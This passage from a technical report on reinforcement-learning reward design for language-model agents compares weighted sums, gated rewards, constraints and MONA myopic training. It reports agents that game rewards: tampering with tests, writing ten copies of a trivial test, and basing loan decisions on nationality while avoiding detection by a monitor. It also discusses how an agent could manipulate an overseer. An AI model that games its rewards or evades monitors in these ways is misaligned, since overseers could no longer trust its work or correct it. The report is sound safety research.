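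GRPO favours the auxiliary reward here because that action has the higher total reward, as any good optimiser would. The theorem shows that a small advantage in reliability, here 0.09 units of reward, is enough to cause this. With approval and outcome reward, either signal could be the easier one to satisfy. An agent may find it easier to write patches that please the overseer than patches that work, or easier to tamper with tests than to get past a careful reader.

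### How GRPO can erase a small weight

Under GRPO, giving the auxiliary signal a small weight can fail to give the main signal strict priority, because GRPO compares each response only with others in the same group. With exact averages, a large enough ratio between the two weights would reproduce strict priority.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.001. On a hard problem, all eight responses are wrong, but one is short. The short response gets a reward of 0.001 and the other seven get zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight, so the short response has an advantage of roughly 2.5, just as it would if brevity had a weight of 1.

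This happens more often on harder problems. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, for groups of eight when no response can satisfy both signals.

| Primary success rate ρ | Policy starts at 85% primary-favouring | Policy starts at 60% auxiliary-favouring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Any fraction below 1 | Any fraction below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
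| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

When ρ is 0.2 or less, even the favourable starting policy ends up at the auxiliary-favouring action for every fraction tested, down to 0.001. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so one weight can't suit them all. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helps, because a small weight then has a small effect. In the model, any fraction below ρ is then safe, though this limit also shrinks as problems get harder.

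A large weight on approval has the same weakness. If the overseer rejects all eight responses equally, approval cancels out and outcome reward alone determines which of them GRPO reinforces. If one of them passed the tests by tampering, training reinforces the tampering.

A large fixed penalty can still reinforce rule violations. *ToolRLA* (2026), a reward design for agents that use software tools, subtracts 10 for any compliance violation. An otherwise perfect attempt that breaks a rule then scores about −7, below every compliant attempt. When a GRPO group contains both kinds of attempt, the penalty ranks the compliant ones first, as a gate would. But if every attempt in the group breaks a rule, the −10 cancels out and training reinforces the most successful violation. With a gate, all of them would earn zero and none would be reinforced.

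### Making the primary signal the gate

Li and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which uses the reward

primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

In this formula, λ is a fixed bonus, not a Lagrange multiplier. With λ = 1, a response that satisfies both signals earns 1, one that satisfies only the primary signal earns 0.5, and all others earn 0.

A response that satisfies only the auxiliary signal earns 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. The primary-favouring action now has the higher average reward, by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's expected updates converge to this action from any starting policy and for any λ > 0, provided ρ > 0 and η < 1. Convergence can be very slow, taking 1.2 million updates in one calculation with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95.

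The designer also has to decide which signal should be the gate, or "anchor". Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each signal for 300 steps, measure how far each copy drifts from the original, and choose the signal that causes the least drift. A hack is usually something the original model almost never did, so they expect a signal that is easy to hack to make the model drift far.

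The choice of anchor can depend on which model's text is used to measure drift. They use text written by the trained copy, which contains the new behaviour. In their tests, the copy trained on the auxiliary signal drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as the one trained on correctness, so the method chose correctness every time. On text from the original model, which rarely contains the hack, brevity caused less drift than correctness in the larger of their two main models, so the method would have wrongly chosen brevity as the anchor.

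Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not make a signal trustworthy. In their three-action model, the method favours the signal whose best behaviour was already more common in the original model. If a chatbot already flatters people, an overseer who rewards flattery will cause little drift, so the method could choose that overseer's signal as the anchor.

### Tests on mathematics and programs

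The main experiments trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The primary signal rewarded a correct final answer. In the "brief" setting, the auxiliary signal rewarded responses shorter than 200 tokens. In the "negative" setting, it rewarded any final answer below zero, to imitate a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

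The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
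| Minimum of the two | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Lagrangian | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| Gate on correctness | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

Models trained on the equal sum learned to write nine-token guesses in the brief setting and gave negative answers almost every time in the negative setting. The 90/10 weighting avoided this in only one of the four cases. On the smaller model in the negative setting, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers. On a 30-billion-parameter model, training on the equal sum kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, but then accuracy fell to 4.4%. With the gate, accuracy ended at 71.1%.

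The minimum rule is stricter than TAG because it gives credit only when a response satisfies both signals. The simplest gate, applied to a pass/fail test result, is the same rule. The minimum rule did much worse than TAG because, in the model, each of the two main actions satisfies both signals with probability η, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the primary-favouring action. TAG avoids this problem by giving some credit for the primary signal alone.

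The gate shortened responses by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger one, but the share of problems solved was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. On the smaller model, 39% of responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% under correctness-only training, even though such responses received no reward. Learning to give short correct answers may have also made the model more likely to give short wrong ones.

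Li and colleagues then trained the same models to write programs, with passing all tests as the primary signal. They tried two auxiliary signals, one rewarding programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds and the other rewarding those that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved. With the 3-millisecond signal, the equal sum taught models to write programs that exit immediately. The smaller model then solved none of the new problems and the larger one solved 10.8%, compared with 33.5% and 58.5% for the gate. With the 60-millisecond signal, the gate matched or slightly beat correctness-only training and produced faster programs. The programming experiments did not include the 90/10, minimum or Lagrangian rules.

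The exact size of the bonus mattered little. As λ varied from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model in the brief setting, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%. But in all these experiments the gate was a reliable check against known answers or tests, so they don't show what happens when the gate can be wrong.

### What the Lagrangian result covers

The Lagrangian rows in the table are weaker evidence against constraints than they look, because the constraint applied to the auxiliary signal. Li and colleagues maximised correctness while requiring at least half of all responses to satisfy the auxiliary signal. In the negative setting, only about 5% of problems have a negative answer, so any model that met the constraint had to get at least 45% of its answers wrong.

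The multiplier started at 0.5. Once more than half of the responses satisfied the auxiliary signal, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty updates, leaving correctness as the only reward. The models still didn't recover, probably because by then they produced so few properly worked solutions that training had little to reinforce.

This failure to recover is a risk for constrained training, because a multiplier that starts too high can do damage that lowering it doesn't undo. But it doesn't show that a minimum on correctness or approval would fail the same way. And although the Lagrangian rule collapsed on two Llama models in the negative setting, both models kept accuracy above 60% in the brief setting, compared with 76.6% for correctness-only training.

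### Making approval the gate

A designer who wants the overseer to have priority needs to reverse the gate:

approval × (1 + λ × outcome) / (1 + λ)

Suppose approval is the easier signal, so it takes the auxiliary role in the model. An agent can either behave in a way that always wins approval but achieves the outcome only with probability η, or pursue the outcome and win approval with probability η.

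The approval-only behaviour earns 1 with probability η and 1/(1 + λ) the rest of the time. The outcome-seeking behaviour earns 1 with probability η and otherwise nothing, because success without approval earns no credit. The approval-only behaviour is therefore ahead by

(1 − η)/(1 + λ)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the approval-seeking behaviour earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.10 for the outcome-seeking behaviour. The difference does not depend on the success rate ρ. A coding agent that always fixes the bug but wins approval 10% of the time would earn less than one that always wins approval but fixes the bug 10% of the time. Raising λ to 9 narrows the gap to 0.19 against 0.10, but no value of λ reverses it. The proof of the first theorem also covers these rewards, so GRPO's expected updates would converge to work that is approved but usually fails.

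Whether this is a failure depends on what the overseer rejected. The gate worked as intended if the outcome-seeking agent was tampering with tests, but if the agent was making honest repairs that the overseer couldn't understand, the gate trained it to stop making them. The designer chooses which signal the gate protects, and the reward alone can't show whether that choice was right.

The reversed gate still rewards useful approved work more than useless approved work. With λ = 1, behaviour that is always approved and succeeds half the time earns 0.75, which is more than 0.55. The agent can therefore improve if it comes across such behaviour during training. A designer could remove the credit for approval alone, but that restores the minimum rule, under which the two behaviours in this example earn the same.

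### Other gated designs

*Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts rule-following first for a tutoring agent that maintains a student's files and progress records. Before training, 169 of 180 attempts passed a check on teaching content, but 77 of those failed a check on how the agent handled the records or the task. In one case, the agent explained a concept well but then updated the student's profile as if the student had done some work.

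Their reward is zero if a program finds any critical violation, such as a change to a protected file or an unsupported change to the student's recorded mastery. Otherwise it gives 35% of the credit for making the required changes, 35% for doing things in the right order and 30% for teaching quality. The model's strict success rate rose from 51.47% before training to 80.74% after, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. It does show that a gate can work well when it checks for specific forbidden acts, which is easier than judging whether work is good overall.

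A gate can also filter training data. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) samples several attempts at each task, keeps those that succeed without a forbidden action, and trains the model to imitate them. This needs no penalty weight, because a single violation excludes an attempt. But the filter can exclude legitimate work. Of 71 successful attempts that contained a forbidden action, 26 contained a change the task had asked for.

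*AUDITPLAN* (2026) makes a chat model state a plan for handling a possibly harmful prompt before answering it. A safe answer earns its main reward only if the plan is correct. A safe answer with the wrong plan gets a penalty, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. An unsafe answer after a correct plan gets the largest penalty. The design has no Lagrange multiplier, but it adds five weighted terms outside the gate, so the designer must still choose weights.

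Other designs give credit for intermediate steps only when the final answer is correct. In *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a model solving visual reasoning problems can earn at most 0.10 if its final answer is wrong. A well-formatted correct answer earns 0.35, and up to about 1.21 if its intermediate results match a reference solution. Good steps therefore can't make up for a wrong answer, but a correct answer reached by a different method may earn much less than one that follows the reference.

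Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum of correctness and four measures of good behaviour, such as basing answers on retrieved text. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on new questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then gated the behaviour terms by multiplying them by a smooth function of correctness, which is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a fully correct one. In a later comparison, an agent trained without the gate did worse but did not collapse.

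Some systems do well without a gate. *RLVP* (2026) adds a penalty for rule violations to the outcome reward and reports that nearly 100% of episodes were free of violations, with high task success. In one test, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, while the total number of actions stayed about the same. Task success did not clearly change, but the small model used in that test rarely completed the tasks anyway. When an agent can follow the rules and still do its task, the two signals conflict less, so the choice between a sum and a gate matters less.

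### When every attempt passes

If every response in a group passes the gate, their ranking depends only on the second signal, and normalisation can exaggerate tiny differences in it. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a variant of GRPO that normalises each signal separately before adding them.

Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct, and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 below the others. Its combined score is −2.47. In another group, where four responses are correct with full auxiliary scores and four are wrong, each wrong response gets −1.87. A trivial difference in style can therefore leave a correct response with a lower score than a wrong response gets in another group. TAG can also penalize a correct response heavily. If seven of eight responses satisfy both signals and one satisfies only the primary signal, that response has an advantage of about −2.5,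 whatever the size of λ. *GDEPO* (2026) notes more generally that a correct attempt can have a negative advantage once the reward includes other components.

Leng and colleagues adjust the auxiliary scores in each group so that they never reverse the primary signal's ranking and are equal for all responses with a perfect primary score. On three models, this raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 54.3 to 58.7, from 58.4 to 64.0 and from 53.9 to 59.1. Dropping the auxiliary signals instead raised mathematics scores by more than seven points but lowered writing scores by more than four.

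The mathematics result suggests that a second signal can do harm even when it only breaks ties, contrary to the assumption behind strict priority. In these experiments, ranking shorter correct answers above longer ones lowered accuracy, and scores were at least 6.6 points higher when all correct answers counted equally. This is probably because one network handles every problem, so what it learns on problems it can already solve also affects its answers to those it can't. Ranking approved repairs by their test results could lower approval on other tasks in the same way.

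### When no attempt passes

The main weakness of a gate is that it provides no guidance until some attempt gets through. If every response in a GRPO group earns zero, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability that a group provides no signal when each attempt independently passes with probability p and the group has G attempts:

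p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term covers groups where everything passes, and the second covers groups where nothing does.

Adding a second requirement can leave many more groups with no signal. Suppose 30% of attempts pass the tests and, independently, the overseer approves 30%. If passing the tests is enough to earn the reward, about 6% of groups of eight provide no signal. If an attempt also needs approval, only 9% of attempts earn the reward, and about 47% of groups provide no signal.

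On hard problems, every sampled answer can fail even a single requirement. Agrawal and colleagues found that, across two training sets and two model sizes, every sampled answer was wrong on 42% to 83% of mathematics problems before training and on 39% to 78% after one pass through the data. If training also penalises drift from the starting model, the penalty still applies to these groups of answers and may undo some of the model's progress. StructReward excludes groups with nearly identical rewards, which prevents unstable updates but doesn't help the model solve those problems.

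Verma warns that a strict gate on a hard task can mean almost nothing earns a reward, as at the start of training. The suggested remedies are to train on worked examples first, give partial credit or begin with easier tasks.

For a gate on approval, partial credit could come from approval itself:

reward = A if A < c, otherwise 1 + O

With c = 0.80, S earns 0.40, P earns 3, Q earns 6 and R earns 7, so R still wins. If the overseer rejects every attempt, those with higher approval still earn more, so the agent can work towards the threshold. Test results count only once approval reaches the threshold. The drawback is that approved work earns 1 even if it passes no tests, so useless approved work again earns more than successful work that the overseer rejects.

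Agrawal and colleagues train on correct answers alone when a group contains both right and wrong ones. If all the answers are wrong, they fall back on a model that scores each reasoning step. Average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. When they trained on step scores all the time, those scores rose while correctness stayed flat, so limiting the fallback to failed groups reduces the opportunity for hacking. But the step scores matched correctness less well on harder problems, which are most likely to trigger the fallback.

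## Should later outcomes be optimised at all?

Weighted sums, thresholds, priority orders and gates require different amounts of approval, but all of them let an early step earn credit for a reward that arrives at the end of the episode. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as the underlying problem. If every step of a hack looks acceptable, a rule that puts approval first doesn't exclude the hack, and outcome reward then favours it. They expect ordinary training with step ratings to produce agents that score highly while following a process that looks good, sometimes through undesired strategies that nobody detects.

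In the bug-fixing example, a hack of this kind beat every honest repair. MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' one-step method, can use the same ratings but changes which rewards train which steps.

### One step at a time

MONA trains each action on r(s, a) + approval(s, a) and ignores rewards from later steps, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. For instance, the bug-fixing agent might write a small program that reproduces the bug. This action gets no reward from the final tests, but it does get approval from an overseer who expects the program to help.

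The change to the training code is small. Farquhar and colleagues collect ordinary episodes, split them into one-step episodes, add approval to the rewards and run the usual policy-gradient update.

Because MONA adds its two signals, a large immediate reward can still outweigh disapproval. If the bug-fixing agent could tamper with the tests and submit its patch in a single action, that action would earn 10 + 0.40, compared with 6 + 0.80 for submitting the honest repair R. A designer could instead require a minimum level of approval and have the agent maximise immediate reward among the actions that meet it. That would exclude the tampering, but most steps in a long task bring no immediate reward. On those steps all the acceptable actions would tie, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a good one to a mediocre one. MONA's protection against multi-step hacks comes from its short horizon,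 so a designer could keep that horizon and change how the two signals are combined.

### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues state their main theoretical result in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score better by controlling that quantity directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each event to whatever it affects. They then use a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, under which a single decision creates a control incentive over a quantity X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to something in the agent's objective.

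In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path runs through every later state:

action → immediate state → next state → … → later state → later reward

The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. For example, when it writes tests for its own code, it can affect the code's score by making the tests easier or harder to pass.

Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to the objective for that action. According to the theorem, the agent has a control incentive only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval for the current step.

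The proof follows from the diagram in a few lines, so the result depends on the diagram being accurate. The diagram assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before rating a step, the diagram needs an arrow from later outcomes to approval. Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is.

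Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour disappears. A MONA agent may write easy tests for some other reason, and its immediate reward in the next step then favours code that does just enough to pass them. A rater who checks only whether tests are correct may even rate easy tests slightly higher, because they are harder to get wrong. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent can stumble into a multi-step hack this way, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for one. They add that a model may pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere, even if its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage them.

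### Would a constraint on approval be enough?

A developer who wants to keep long-horizon outcome reward can apply the approval constraint to each step or to the whole episode. The table compares the incentives that remain under these two designs and under MONA.

| Design | Can an early step earn credit for a later outcome? | Other incentives that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise outcome over the whole episode, with a minimum approval for every step | Yes | Reach situations in which the overseer will accept more profitable actions |
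| Maximise outcome over the whole episode, with a minimum total approval | Yes | Build up spare approval and spend it on a bad step, or influence later ratings |
| Maximise immediate outcome plus immediate approval (MONA) | No | Make the current step look better than it is |

Suppose an agent writes ten tests and then code, and the overseer checks only whether each test is correct. With thorough tests, the best code the agent can write passes seven. With easy tests, trivial code passes all ten. Both sets of tests get full marks from the overseer, so both satisfy any approval threshold, whether it applies to each step or to the total. The agent then chooses the easy tests because they raise its later score by three points. Giving approval strict priority doesn't help either, because the two sets tie on approval. Under MONA, the later score doesn't affect the test-writing step, so those three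 points give the agent no reason to choose the easy tests.

A minimum for every step is still better than a minimum for the total. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that adding up future step rewards is a primary cause of reward hacking in models trained on step ratings. Valuing an action by the lowest future reward instead of the sum substantially reduces the problem, and has much the same effect as setting a minimum for every step.

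Averages have a related weakness if the agent decides what counts as a step. *ScalePRM* (2025), a study of models that grade reasoning, found that some training schemes led models to split simple operations into many easy steps, which raised the share marked correct. Other schemes led models to put the whole solution into one step. A floor on every step would remove the benefit of adding easy steps, but neither a floor nor a minimum rule helps when every step of a hack looks good.

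### A monitor that found almost nothing

Farquhar and colleagues come closest to testing this point in their Loan Application experiment. A language model agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A second copy of the model, acting as a monitor, reads the whole summary and rates any discussion of the applicant's nationality from 0 to 10. Each point lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent also receives +1 if its decision matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

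The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the label, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore get an average score of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on the decision, while one that uses it can average 1. The desired behaviour is to ignore nationality and accept the lower score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that scored above 0.4, although the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. One summary in a hundred with a rating of 2 would produce an average penalty of 0.002. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label the same. The agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent, trained with the same monitor and rewards, scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect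 its score.

If we define approval as one minus the penalty, the ordinary agent's average approval was above 0.998, which would have met almost any threshold a designer might set. Under strict priority with even a small slack, it would have tied with the MONA agent on approval and beaten it on outcome. A gate would have let nearly all of its episodes through.

A Lagrange multiplier would not have helped either. *CAPO* (2026), a method for improving agents' prompts under constraints, states that, in general, a constraint satisfied with slack has a multiplier of zero at the solution. With a multiplier of zero, training on the loan task would have continued on outcome reward alone.

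This is an inference, because the experiment added the monitor's penalty to the reward and never imposed a constraint. The inference gains support from an experiment in which the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the agent earned more for discussing nationality. The results were much the same, and the ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. If rewarding and penalising such mentions lead to the same behaviour, then ignoring them, as a multiplier of zero does, probably would too.

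The same mistake limits what the experiment shows about monitoring. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the monitor taught the agent to hide anything. If the model had mentioned nationality at first, a constraint would have had some effect early in training, and the result might have been different.

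The researchers also checked whether the hack needed two steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy decided almost as well from these summaries as the agent did, so the agent was mainly exploiting how an untrained model reads them. Later, the agent outperformed the copy by a wider margin, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

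### Correct tests that check very little

The Test-driven Development experiment uses the programming task described at the start of this report. The rater gives each test 1 point if it is both valid and correct, 0.3 if it is only one of these, and 0 if it is neither. The rater deliberately ignores coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests check. The test score counts one tenth as much as the code score.

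After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the agents' own tests, while MONA scored higher on high-quality tests that the agents never saw.

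A constraint on approval should have made little difference here too, because ten copies of a correct test earn full marks. The agent didn't need to give up approval to gain outcome reward, so giving the test score a larger weight should not have helped either.

The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers told Gemini, which was already good at such problems, to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack, but the MONA agent had nothing new to learn.

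Agents trained over a long horizon don't always learn the hack. In another experiment, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as inconclusive, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Agents trained on the whole series tried several ways of doing this but returned to ordinary competitive bidding, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to longer episodes and two agents learning at once. A long horizon makes a multi-step hack rewarding, but the agent still has to discover it and learn to repeat it.

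### Approval must not depend on the outcome

MONA needs an overseer who can judge a step's value without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to do this, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer rates an action | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after it | They reject good plans that they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | They reject good plans whose value they can't see |
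| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | The predictor may expect a high score because it has spotted a hack, and not tell the overseer |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The action may steer them into completing a hack without realising it |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
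| Has the agent finish the task for real and uses the result | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness to be the right choice in many cases, and based the approval in their main experiments on this principle.

They also tested approval based on results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen model, which did not learn during training, and used the outcome of its decision as approval for the summary. The agent being trained couldn't coordinate with its own later step, because the frozen model now made the decision that counted. The agent still learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Each step had a one-step objective, but the approval for the summary depended on the outcome of the later decision.

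*The Horizon Gap* describes nearly all of the work it surveys on step-level rewards for agents as an attempt to get frequent feedback without people having to label each step. One way to do that is to work backwards from results, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does to estimate how much each step contributed. This helps when the outcome measure is sound, but if the measure is flawed, a step that sets up a hack gets credit for the hack's success. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step ratings derived from outcomes.

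### Longer horizons in a small grid

Camera Dropbox is a simple simulated task that allows longer episodes. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. The agent can hack the task by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both boxes into the hole for a double reward.

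Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports figures from data the original researchers released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. These figures come from the original runs, so they confirm what the published data contain but do not independently replicate the experiment.

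For this comparison, the researchers calculated approval exactly by computing the best policy for the intended task and using its expected future return. A real overseer would not have this value, so Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on example episodes. One estimated the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and approval was the first estimate minus the second.

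The best agent trained this way also never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most of Heath's results come from a single run. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking may only reflect too little training. Longer training might teach the agent the task, the hack or both.

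Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between one step and the full episode. In this M-step version, the agent maximises the rewards from the next M steps plus approval for the state it then reaches. Later rewards don't count, whereas a discount factor would only shrink them. As M increased, agents went from failing at the task, to doing it as intended, to hacking. With exact approval, a one-step horizon was enough to learn the task. Noisier approval required a longer horizon, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

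The safe range of horizons depends on the hack. In a version of the task where blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could use a longer horizon without learning to cheat. A developer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't calculate this limit and has to guess cautiously. Intermediate horizons also complicate the theory, because rewards beyond the horizon influence the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards within that horizon.

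The researchers also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, to test whether MONA changes the agent's incentives or the agent had merely happened not to try the hack. Under MONA, it unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

### The missing experiment

The direct way to settle the question would be to train a language-model agent on long-horizon outcome reward, with a hard minimum on the approval for every step, and see whether it still learned multi-step hacks. No such experiment appears to have been published as of December 2026, though several studies come close. *IR³* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep hacking below a ceiling, but it measures hacking with an inferred reward model rather than ratings of steps. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) enforces a strict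 limit in every episode, but the limit is on the number of tokens a model may use. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves hacking over several turns to future work and suggests it may be worse on long tasks.

The nearest experiment is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games. A person watched every frame of slowed-down play for four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The person's decisions then trained a classifier, the Blocker, which took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. It replaced each forbidden action with a safe one and penalised the agent, which otherwise maximised its score over the whole game. This sets a minimum on approval for every step, except that the overseer only accepts or rejects actions.

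The agent learned Pong and Space Invaders without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the forbidden outcome was dying on the first level, the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. It did not eliminate deaths because the agent found situations in which the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The agents still kept causing them. In Pong, they did so because they forgot how bad catastrophes were and had to cause more to relearn it. This favours a hard constraint over a large weight when the overseer can recognise each bad action.

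The experiment doesn't cover hacks that an agent spreads over several steps, because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. They point out that when a player is about to lose a point in Pong, it is often too late to prevent it, and the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who blocks only actions that look dangerous in the moment would have let that mistake through.

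### Better overseers and different steps

A defender of constraints can reply that the overseers in these experiments were too weak. An overseer who checked coverage would have marked down ten copies of the same test, and a threshold would then have excluded them. The researchers exposed the loan agent by changing nationalities, and a developer who knew to look for that could include the same check in training. On this view, better approval would have solved both problems without giving up optimisation of long-horizon outcomes.

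Farquhar and colleagues support improving oversight but doubt that it can keep up with agents that find strategies people don't understand. A constraint stops easy tests only if the overseer notices something wrong with them. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by choosing easy tests if the overseer sees no particular benefit in them. An overseer can meet this weaker requirement without having thought of the hack. MONA still fails if the overseer prefers the easy tests, perhaps because they look neater.

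Another possible remedy is to make each step larger. An overseer who saw the tests and the code together would be more likely to notice that both were trivial. For a constraint with a long-horizon objective, larger steps look attractive because they give the overseer more context, and the agent has an incentive to hack whatever the step size. Smaller steps could make things worse, since each part of a hack would look more innocent.

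Under MONA, combining the two steps would put the easy tests and the score they help to earn within the same step. The agent would again have an incentive to write easy tests, and preventing the hack would depend entirely on the overseer catching it. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, provided that a single step can't do unacceptable damage. They warn that this may be a severe restriction for a very capable agent.

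### The case against myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo as a critic of myopic training. His 2020 argument begins with the difficulty of overseeing it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which actions led to it. Myopic training requires the overseer to recognise each good action before seeing its results. Ngo estimated that requiring AlphaGo's developers to understand the value of each move would have delayed the program by years or decades.

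Ngo's second argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

An ordinary long-horizon agent trained on R values every action at M(s, a), as a myopic agent trained on M does. Suppose γ is 1, an action has an approval of 0.8, and the best next action has an approval of 0.9. The first action earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If the episode ends after the second action, that action earns 0.9, so the total is 0.8, the first action's approval.

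Safety therefore depends on the information that approval contains, not on a short horizon alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy for the original reward if approval equals the expected future return under the best policy. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. But if the original reward is flawed, the policy that maximises it may be a hack, and an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly would approve each step of the hack. MONA avoids the hack only if approval reflects what the overseer wants and understands, rather than the most accurate prediction of the final score.

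Ngo's third argument is that an overseer good enough to train a capable agent may also be open to manipulation. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict where the story is going. If the planned novel contains persuasive propaganda and the overseer can predict it in detail, the prediction may sway them, and they will rate the first paragraph more highly. If they can't predict in that much detail, they can't give proper credit for early steps in complex work, such as making a particular bolt that a rocket will need months later.

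This dilemma is less strict than it looks, because an engineer can see that a bolt fits a sensible design without predicting every later stage, and the agent can explain what the bolt is for. But explanations also give the agent a way to mislead the overseer within a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. How much overseers can safely approve on the basis of explanations is an empirical question that experiments with two-step tasks and a four-by-four grid can't answer.

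Ngo also argued that myopic training can still produce an agent that plans ahead, because planning helps it find actions that a far-sighted overseer will like. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith says he thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that motivate such scheming. This is another reason to avoid long-horizon outcome reward. But Carlsmith's concern also covers training on short episodes that is designed to produce long-term planning, which could describe MONA with far-sighted approval.

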